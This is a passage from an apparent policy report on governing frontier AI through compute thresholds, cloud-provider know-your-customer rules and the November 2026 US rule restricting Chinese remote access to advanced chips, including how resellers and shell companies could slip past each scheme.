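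That comparison overstates the gap a little because it counts parameters rather than operations. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so the six-operations rule gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Meta's model and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, not a twentieth, which is still a large difference for a law with a single fixed threshold.

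*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, the requirement falls tenfold in 27 months. Performance that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in January 2026, when California's SB 53 came into force, would take 10^25 by the spring of 2028, and the law would no longer apply to a model trained to that level.

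McCandlish said that most of 2026's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so SB 53 already seems to miss them. If Anthropic counts compute as the act does, those models weren't "frontier models" in California, and the act didn't require transparency reports for them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is more likely to cover them.

None of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand-token answer. If it first reasons for a million tokens, it uses a thousand times as many operations and will often solve much harder problems, but its training compute is the same.

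Both the EU and California include reinforcement learning in the compute total, so it is less of a loophole than people sometimes suggest. But including it makes the total harder to interpret. A billion operations of reinforcement learning may improve a model's programming ability far more than a billion operations spent predicting web pages, and the laws count both equally.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but still defend thresholds as a first filter. They argue that compute is the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and because it rises with cost, a threshold spares small companies. They think tests of the finished model, rather than compute, should decide what precautions a developer takes.

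Under the EU's law, a provider over the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is. An earlier version of California's SB 53 was closer to this approach. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold and dropped an audit requirement to meet opponents' concerns. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is now exempt from California's frontier rules however capable it is, and only a new law can change that.

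Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. If it is meant to track whoever is at the frontier, it should rise as the largest training runs grow, whereas if it is meant to catch every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as training gets more efficient and will eventually reach a level that thousands of companies can afford. Both the European and Californian legislatures chose to track the frontier. The European Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and California's legislature wrote in SB 53's preamble of tracking the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. It also conceded that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and need legislation of their own.

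The threshold is still useful for that narrower purpose. A company that uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model is almost certainly trying to build one of the best in the world, so it is reasonable to make it answer questions. But by the end of 2026, a regulator could no longer assume, as it could in 2023, that a model far below the threshold was well behind the leaders.

### Regulating the company instead

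*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes instead that the law apply to a developer as a whole once it reaches a certain size, which a regulator could measure by its annual spending on AI research and development. The duties would cover everything risky the company does, including models it never releases and how it guards its secrets.

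This approach has an advantage when capacity is fungible, because a company's accounts show its total spending on computing across all sellers. It doesn't matter how many resellers are in the chain or how the company divides its GPU-hours between models. Auditors and investors already check those accounts for other reasons. The approach also covers more than final training runs, which are a minority of research spending, so OpenAI's experiments would count along with its products.

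Spending of $1 billion a year is a good sign of a frontier laboratory, but a spending threshold set that high would miss a developer that gets close to the frontier for $50 million. A company can also stay below the threshold by moving work into a separate firm, so the law would need a rule for combining the two firms' spending. California and New York already regulate partly by company size through their revenue tests, but these apply only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold.

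### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading laboratories began arguing about a measure other than compute. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

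Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If p₁ to p_N are those probabilities, then:

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

A model that assigns the correct token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next has a perplexity of 4 over the two. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

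Perplexity improves steadily as developers use more compute to train on text, and also as they use the same compute more efficiently. It therefore avoids the main objection to FLOP counts, which is that they miss efficiency gains. It also doesn't depend on whose chips the developer used.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could make a model much better at programming while leaving it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of text.

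Perplexity has a further drawback for a government that wants early warning. The test can't be run until the model exists and its developer hands it over. OpenAI and Anthropic might agree, but a developer that hides its training runs would not. But its suppliers would still have records of the chips it rented.

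## What would know-your-customer rules make cloud providers find out?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to identify its customers, verify the information they give and judge the risk they pose. Banks have followed such rules for decades, but in 2023 no US law required cloud companies to verify who was renting their chips. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 what information cloud companies collected before opening an account, it heard that this varied, but that most asked for an email address and a means of payment.

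### Checks on the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed KYC checks for customers who rent enough computing to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim were concerned partly that export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them. They opposed a ban on renting, partly because a provider can switch off a customer's access at any moment, while chips can't be recalled once they are in China.

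The checks would start from a compute threshold, which the government would review regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4, or roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At late-2026 prices, renting enough H100s to reach that level would cost $35 million to $52 million. The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and keep a running total, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

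The customer would have to provide proof of incorporation, its registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also have to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would record each person's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number, and check the answers against government registries. The customer would also explain in general terms what it wanted the computing for.

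The provider would keep these records and note any above-threshold capacity it supplied or refused. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer fitted a high-risk profile. Warning signs might include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. An American start-up with none of these signs could therefore train a frontier model without being reported, although investigators could later ask for the provider's records on it. Officials could also order a provider to suspend any customer that broke the rules.

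Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because most customers use very little compute, a few use enormous amounts, and hardly any are near the threshold. That was a fair description of 2023. But a customer's running total includes experiments and all its other computing. Egan and Heim thought this total might be two to four times the compute used in the training run itself, while Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI, measured by spending, implies about ten times. A busy company could therefore cross the threshold without training a model that comes close to it. That does little harm if the company only has to prove its identity, but a list of such customers would be a poor guide to who is training frontier models.

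### What a provider can work out from its bills

In December, Heim and Egan (2023) developed the idea in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They argued that providers could apply a threshold without looking inside customers' jobs, because they already record chip type and hours for billing. A provider can use those records to calculate the most operations a customer could have performed.

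This is right, but the maximum assumes that the chips always run at full speed. At full 16-bit speed, 10^26 operations, the threshold Heim and Egan had come to support, would take 28 million H100-hours, against 70 million at 40% utilisation. A provider that assumed full speed would issue the 50% warning after 14 million hours, and one that assumed 40% would issue it after 35 million. The first would bother many more customers, while the second could be late in noticing a developer with unusually efficient code or 8-bit arithmetic. A KYC rule would have to specify what utilisation to assume.

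Heim and Egan suggested two ways to catch customers who stay under the threshold by splitting up their work. Providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing they had contracted to each region, so that officials could spot a sudden rise in small Chinese orders. Providers could also compare customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without seeing the rest. A provider would then learn that a customer near the threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere. But a customer that used a different shell company at each provider would produce no match unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

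### The 2024 proposal for foreign customers

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its own rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covered customers of any size, but only foreign ones. The rule combined two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could catch up. The second was President Biden's AI order of October 2023.

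Every US company that rents out computing infrastructure would have needed a written customer identification programme covering storage and free trials as well as GPU clusters. The provider would first have had to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes companies organised under US law. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not have applied to that account. Otherwise, the provider would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, verify the customer's identity before opening the account, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or fell out of use. Providers could have chosen their own methods, as long as these gave them a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was.

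Under the BIS proposal, an American reseller would have counted as a provider and had the same duties. An American company supplying a foreign reseller would have had to make the reseller run an equivalent programme, certify that programme to the Commerce Department every year, and produce a copy within ten days if asked. If the supplier knew that the reseller had failed to fix a problem with its checks, the supplier would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

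None of this would have given the supplier the names of the reseller's customers. The supplier would have had a description of how the reseller checked its customers, but the reseller would have kept the results, perhaps in a country where American investigators get little help.

Customers' names would have passed from resellers to their suppliers only in reports of large AI training runs. A provider would have had to report a transaction within 15 days of learning that it could let a foreign person train a large model with potential for use in cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would have had to report to its supplier, which would have passed the report to the Commerce Department. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't have avoided reporting by deliberately not asking. The report would have included the customer's name, its ultimate beneficial owner, the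 estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates and the type of chip. BIS left the size of a reportable model to a later notice, though Biden's order had set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations.

The proposal would also have let the Commerce Secretary forbid or restrict accounts through "special measures". These could apply to a foreign person who used or resold American computing for cyberattacks, or to everyone in a country where many people did so. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, long enough for a developer to finish two 90-day training runs.

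### Objections, and what became of the proposal

BIS received 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some suggested other definitions of a large AI model. Others warned that honest developers would move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the identity checks. The technology-policy think tank ITIF agreed with the aim but expected the measures to fail. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) also argued that the measures would make American providers less competitive and that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks.

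The Department had heard similar complaints when it first asked for views in 2021. Commenters said that skilled hackers would evade identity checks, that compliance would be expensive, and that the data collection had to respect European privacy law. In response, the Department let each provider fit its checks to its own risks, did not require providers to verify national identity numbers, and offered exemptions to companies with good anti-abuse programmes.

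The point about evasion is stronger for hackers than for AI developers. A hacker may need one server for an afternoon and can rent it with a stolen identity. A developer who needs thousands of connected chips for months will have to negotiate with a sales team, which a stolen identity is unlikely to fool. But the developer can afford lawyers to set up a genuine company whose paperwork reveals little.

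Privacy is a serious objection to a rule that covers every foreigner who rents a web server, but a much weaker one to a rule with a high compute threshold. Heim and Egan noted that KYC compliance cost financial firms in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022, but those firms have to check every customer. Only a handful of companies would come near 10^26 operations, and they already give most of the same documents to their banks.

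The fear of losing business abroad is harder to answer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that BIS has no jurisdiction over non-US providers and, in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, urged the agency to agree on common rules with allies. A hidden developer has little reason to submit to an American provider's checks if it can rent the same chips from a non-US provider.

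BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposal by December 2026, and providers do not have to follow a proposed rule. The proposal also lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which contained the instructions on training reports and foreign resellers. The 2021 order is still in force. In March 2026 Trump continued the national emergency on which it rests, and his notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the orders issued to deal with that emergency. A final rule could therefore still make providers identify foreign customers, and could include special measures. It might also revive some of the reseller duties, because the 2021 order covers foreign sub-lessees. Requiring reports of training runs would probably take a new order or a different law.

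### KYC as a condition of selling chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put know-your-customer requirements into a final rule in January 2026, but the companies that have to do the checking are in China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to customers in China and Macau. BIS used to presume that it would refuse a licence for these exports. It now decides case by case when the exporter meets a list of conditions.

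The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures must prevent remote access by military and intelligence users, weapons programmes, and companies on the US export blacklist. The exporter must also list any intended remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the corporate group) has its headquarters there. If the buyer rents out capacity, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer the parameters of models trained on the chips to users who aren't named on the licence, unless BIS agrees.

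The rule has no compute threshold, doesn't require reports of how much compute each customer uses, and doesn't specify what the buyer's procedures should contain. In practice, a Chinese cloud company would screen mostly Chinese customers on behalf of the US government. BIS says it will routinely confirm what exporters certify, but American officials can't easily inspect a data centre in Shenzhen. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also required licences for some data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

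### A provider, a reseller and a shell company

Suppose a US provider rents 32,500 H100s to a reseller for 90 days. The reseller rents all of them to a shell company owned by an AI developer that wants to stay hidden. The developer uses the chips for one training run of 10^26 operations. For the January 2026 rule, suppose instead that the provider is a Chinese cloud company that has bought H200s from an American exporter.

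| Scheme | Whom the provider must identify | Who must identify the shell company | Where the duty stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | The reseller and its beneficial owners | Possibly the provider, or the reseller if it is American | Usually at the reseller |
| Heim and Egan, December 2023 | The reseller and its beneficial owners | A foreign reseller, under Biden's order | At the reseller, now that the order is gone |
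| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024, foreign reseller | The reseller and its beneficial owners | The reseller | At the first foreign reseller's own customers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024, US reseller | The reseller, to confirm that it is American | The reseller | At the shell company, if its owners are American |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2026 | Intended remote users in the eight places or with parents there | The Chinese provider, by its own procedures | Unclear for users who arrive after the licence |

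Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the reseller crosses a GPT-4-sized threshold in less than three weeks, and the provider checks its papers and owners but may find nothing wrong with them. The list of possible duties includes investigating "sublessors of the compute" where relevant. Strictly, a sublessor is the company that rents the chips out again, which here is the reseller. Egan and Heim presumably meant the company that receives them, but they don't explain when this is relevant or how far down the chain of resale the provider must look. Banks face the same problem when a customer holds money for other people. Egan and Heim define a compute provider broadly enough to include the reseller, so an American reseller might itself have to check the shell company. A foreign reseller would be outside the scheme unless its government had joined.

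The 2024 proposal, which went furthest, would have required a foreign reseller to verify the shell company and its foreign beneficial owners, and to report the training run if it knew of it. If the reseller knew but didn't report the run, the provider would have had no list of the reseller's customers from which to notice the omission. If that reseller sold to a second foreign reseller, it would have had to identify the second as its customer, but not to impose an identification programme on it. The shell company, as the second reseller's customer, could then have remained unknown to everyone but the second reseller.

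Even a reseller that followed the proposed rules might not have identified the developer, because the proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual. If the shell company belonged to a developer with hundreds of shareholders, none of whom held 25%, the reseller's file might have contained only the name of a manager who controlled the shell.

If the reseller, the shell company and the owners were all American, the rule would have stopped applying once the reseller had taken reasonable care to confirm this, and nobody would have had to report the training run. That made sense in a rule against foreign hackers, but it would have let an American laboratory keep a training run secret by using a shell company in Delaware.

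In the Chinese version of the case, the exporter must list the shell company if it is an intended user at the time of the licence application. The rule's test of where the ultimate parent has its headquarters suits this case better than a search for individual owners, because it is aimed at the company behind the shell. But if the shell company first rents the chips six months after they arrive, identifying its parent depends on the provider's own procedures, and the provider may have left the checking to the reseller.

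The developer could also split its training run between two resellers supplied by two different providers. Every company in both chains could then identify its own customer correctly, but neither of BIS's rules requires anyone to add up the compute used across the two halves.

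## What does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 limit?

American export controls restrict who may buy advanced AI chips, but until November 2026 they did little to restrict who could rent them. The gap goes back to a January 2009 letter in which BIS (2009) told a company that selling computing time over the internet did not count as exporting, because the seller wasn't shipping or transmitting anything to the customer. Providers therefore had no duty to ask customers' nationality. The main exception was for a provider that knew its service would help someone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

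The company had also raised a problem with dynamic allocation, in which software gives each customer whichever machines are free. Exporters could send some computers abroad without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely, but the company couldn't tell who was using which machine. BIS agreed that the condition was impractical for systems with dynamic allocation and did not apply it to them. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the 2009 reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it.

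The rules on buying chips became much stricter in November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea. When exporters asked in 2026 whether the requirement still applied, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, but let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had. A company in Shenzhen therefore couldn't have H100s shipped to its Malaysian subsidiary without a licence, but the subsidiary could rent H100s from a Malaysian company.

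### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

The best-documented cases are ordinary commercial rentals. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. A month later the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud provider. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes both cases and adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. These rentals were legal at the time. TechSpot quotes a data centre executive in Singapore who called them "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware while complying with the export rules.

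US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Shipping them there without a licence would have been illegal under the old rules too. If the suspicions are right, the Megaspeed case shows a failure to enforce the law, whereas the INF Tech and Tencent deals show a gap in it.

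Nobody knows how much computing Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the total is likely around 670,000 H100-equivalents, if press reports are accurate, and cites an estimate of about 1 million by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The lower amount would increase China's supply of advanced AI computing by about 60%, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS. INF Tech's and Tencent's chips together come to only about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

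### The bill in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to control remote use of chips as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not voted on its companion bill by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The law firm thought Congress might instead add the measure to the annual defence bill. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses.

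The House and Senate texts differ in whom and what they cover. The House bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over any network connection, which could include using an American AI model through a website. The Senate bill covers only customers connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only "infrastructure as a service", meaning rental of the machines themselves. IAPS points out that a Chinese developer could avoid the Senate bill's limits by training on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines for the customer. It wants the Senate to add such platforms, which seems sensible because the chips do the same computation whoever runs them.

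Either bill would only authorise BIS to write regulations, so companies would see no new limits until it did.

### A licence for the chips

BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the Senate to act. The rule took effect on 19 November and controls the supply of chips rather than the rental of computing. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there ("covered customers" below). The same applies to anyone who re-exports the chips from one foreign country to another or transfers them within one. BIS considers applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

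As BIS describes it, the requirement applies to all advanced chips bound for such a data centre, including those meant for other customers. If an operator in Japan with 50,000 H100s rented 800 of them to a Chinese company, its next shipment would need a licence even if every new chip were for a bank in Paris. That gives operators a strong reason to turn covered customers away or house them in a separate building.

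The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. In export law, a change in how someone uses an item can count as a "transfer", even if the item never moves. If a data centre has only Japanese customers at first and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese customer, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that wasn't part of the original export, such as one that bought the chips second-hand. The rule also covers American chips in foreign-made servers, although products with a small share of American content are often exempt from US export controls.

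The rule depends on chips leaving the United States, so it does much less about data centres inside the country. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the US isn't an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. A Chinese developer that loses access to chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent some in Virginia. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control rentals both abroad and in the US.

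### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so a covered customer can have up to 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824) in one data centre without triggering the licence requirement.

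At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform this much computation in a year:

**758 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.54 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP**

That is just under the EU's threshold. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the same chips could perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, close to the estimate for GPT-4. Renting them for the year would cost $16 million to $23 million at the prices given earlier.

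The INF Tech and Tencent rentals were far above the limit. The figures here assume B200s with a TPP of about 36,000 each, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| Capacity | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the limit | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 |
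| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

Individual rentals can be large enough to matter. In 90 days, INF Tech's chips could have trained a model above the EU's threshold, and Tencent's chips could have reached California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in under three months. Tan mentions a contrary argument that individual rentals may be too small to matter, because INF Tech's chips could fine-tune frontier models but were "orders of magnitude" too few to train new ones. Those chips could not have matched Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in any reasonable time.

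The rule limits how much computing power a covered customer can have at once, but not how much computation it can do over time. A Chinese developer that rents 758 H100s for 90 days does 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its provider needs no licence. Renting 7,580 H100s for nine days would give the developer the same amount of computation, but at ten times the permitted capacity. The developer can keep its 758 chips for as long as it likes, but it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the limit prevents a covered customer from training a model of that size in one data centre without a licence.

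A limit on capacity is easier to apply than a compute threshold because the operator doesn't have to guess the utilisation or the numerical precision. It has to know which chips it has and how many each customer can use, and both are in its contracts and inventory.

### Adding up sites, customers and hours

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two Johor sites that work as one system, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the provider needs a licence.

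The rule is less clear when the customer links the chips. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each provider is below the limit, but together the chips can do 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If the developer's own software coordinates all ten sites, they might count as linked, even though each provider may not know that the other nine are involved. If the developer runs a separate experiment at each site, the sites are hardly a unified whole, and the rule would then allow it access to all 7,500 H100s.

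It is also unclear whether a provider must add together the computing it supplies to all its covered customers. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the limit as applying to computing provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes "companies". BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its introduction. A data centre that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms is over the limit if their capacity is combined, but well under it if each firm is counted separately. If firms are counted separately, a data centre could rent 758 H100s to each of a hundred Chinese firms, 75,800 in total, without a licence. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in comments to BIS.

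It is also unclear how the limit applies to rental for part of the day or year. TPP measures speed, so the most natural reading is that a provider crosses the limit as soon as a covered customer can use more than 12 million TPP, even for one night. But in its summary, BIS refers to "significant volumes of compute" and gives no period over which to measure them. If BIS averaged use over a month, a customer could use 1,516 H100s for twelve hours a day and stay at the limit.

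This matters most for spot capacity. A Chinese customer might use no chips on Monday, 3,000 on Tuesday night and 200 on Wednesday. If the limit applies at every moment, the provider's software must cap the customer at 758 H100s, which is easy to program once the provider knows who the customer is. If the limit is an average, the software must keep a running total and cut the customer off when its allowance runs out. Providers can't write the code until they know which method BIS will use.

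With either method, the provider only needs to know how many machines the customer used, so dynamic allocation is a much smaller obstacle now than in 2009, when it defeated the access condition.

### Finding the Chinese parent behind the customer

The rule covers direct and indirect access, so buying through a reseller doesn't by itself avoid it. It also covers computing supplied "for" a covered customer, which would seem to include a Singaporean firm that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence", which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the covered countries.

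The hidden developer in the previous section, which rented 32,500 H100s through a reseller and a shell company, would have about 43 times the permitted capacity. If the chips are in Malaysia and the developer is headquartered in Shenzhen, the rule applies to the provider once it knows this or is aware that this is highly probable. Unlike BIS's 2024 proposal, the rule gives the provider a good reason to ask who the reseller's customers are, because ignoring warning signs could put its future chip supply at risk. But the reseller may lie, and a provider that checks carefully and is still deceived may not have "knowledge".

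The remote-access limit doesn't apply to a hidden developer in San Francisco or Paris, however large the training run. This exclusion is consistent with the rule's purpose, which is to slow down China and other rivals. It is the strictest US rule on renting chips, but it gives the government no information about secret training by a company from a friendly country.

The ultimate-parent test is narrower than the due diligence. A start-up with Chinese founders and many Chinese shareholders can pass the test by moving its headquarters to Singapore, provided no company above it is in a covered country. The provider would learn about the shareholders from its checks but might not need a licence to serve the company. A separate rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies is based on ownership, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User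 Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

### Exemptions, deadlines and five extra countries

The limit doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video a social network plays next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption spares a large legitimate business, but it makes the rule depend on what customers do with the chips. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. If it rented 5,000 H100s for recommendations and moved half of them to a language model, its bill would stay the same, so the provider would need another way to detect the change.

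Data centres that were already providing significant computing to covered customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that plan to expand or will soon need newer chips, but weaker for those that already have all the chips they need for the next few years. Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments for covered customers "contestable". Many of those operators relied on the agency's own opinion that renting out computation was not an export.

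The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The 12 million TPP threshold doesn't apply here, so even a small data centre in Malaysia needs a licence for new chips. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporters meet reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. The licence requirement lets BIS ask who will use the chips before the chips are shipped. Japan isn't on the list, so a Japanese provider can buy chips without a licence as long as its covered customers stay below the limit.

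BIS repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in the same document, having never enforced it. The rule would have capped the chips that many foreign buyers could get each year without a licence.

### Is it a good rule?

The main argument for the rule is consistency. If it is dangerous for a Chinese company to own 15,000 B200s, it is hard to see why using 15,000 that belong to someone else would be safe. The agency's press release (BIS (2026)) makes essentially this argument, that companies shouldn't be able to get round the controls on shipping chips by using the chips remotely in a third country. Physical possession matters for some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, but not for training a language model. Tan adds that licences to buy chips are a better bargaining tool when China has no easy alternative.

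Tan, writing six months before this rule appeared, also sets out the case against such controls. Operators in South-East Asia may decide that American chips come with too much paperwork and buy Chinese ones. That is unlikely to happen quickly, because China is short of chips to export, but the risk will grow as Chinese production does. He also suggests that cutting off rentals now uses up a threat the US might need more later, and gives Beijing another reason to develop its own chips.

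Retaliation is a more immediate concern. When the US extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in weapons and cars. Both governments then suspended their measures under a one-year truce. On 17 November 2026, a day after BIS released its new rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

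BIS may also struggle to enforce the rule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has found BIS overstretched by the hardware controls alone, so most of the checking will fall to the data centres, which have a commercial reason not to check closely. The government can threaten to cut off their chips and to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, but it can only act on those threats if it discovers the evasion.

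The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule come from outside the agency before. The rule is 132 pages long and took effect three days after its release. Companies could not comment beforehand but can do so until 19 January 2027. A normal consultation might have settled how to count customers and hours before providers had to comply, but it would also have given Chinese companies months to rent as much computing capacity as they could.

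Finally, the US may lose a source of intelligence. American law lets the government obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, so Chinese developers that rent from those companies may reveal something about their progress. The US will learn less if the rule drives these developers to Chinese-owned data centres, but may learn more if it drives them to data centres in Virginia, where they would still have access to the chips.

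## Can a provider tell that a customer is training a large model?

A provider usually can, unless the customer tries to hide the training. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than about 512 AI chips generally had to negotiate with the provider, which often built large clusters to the customer's specification. A provider that has just connected 30,000 chips for a customer probably knows roughly what they are for. Detecting disguised training is harder, and distinguishing one model trained with 10^26 operations from ten trained with 10^25 each is harder still.

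### What shows up without reading customer data

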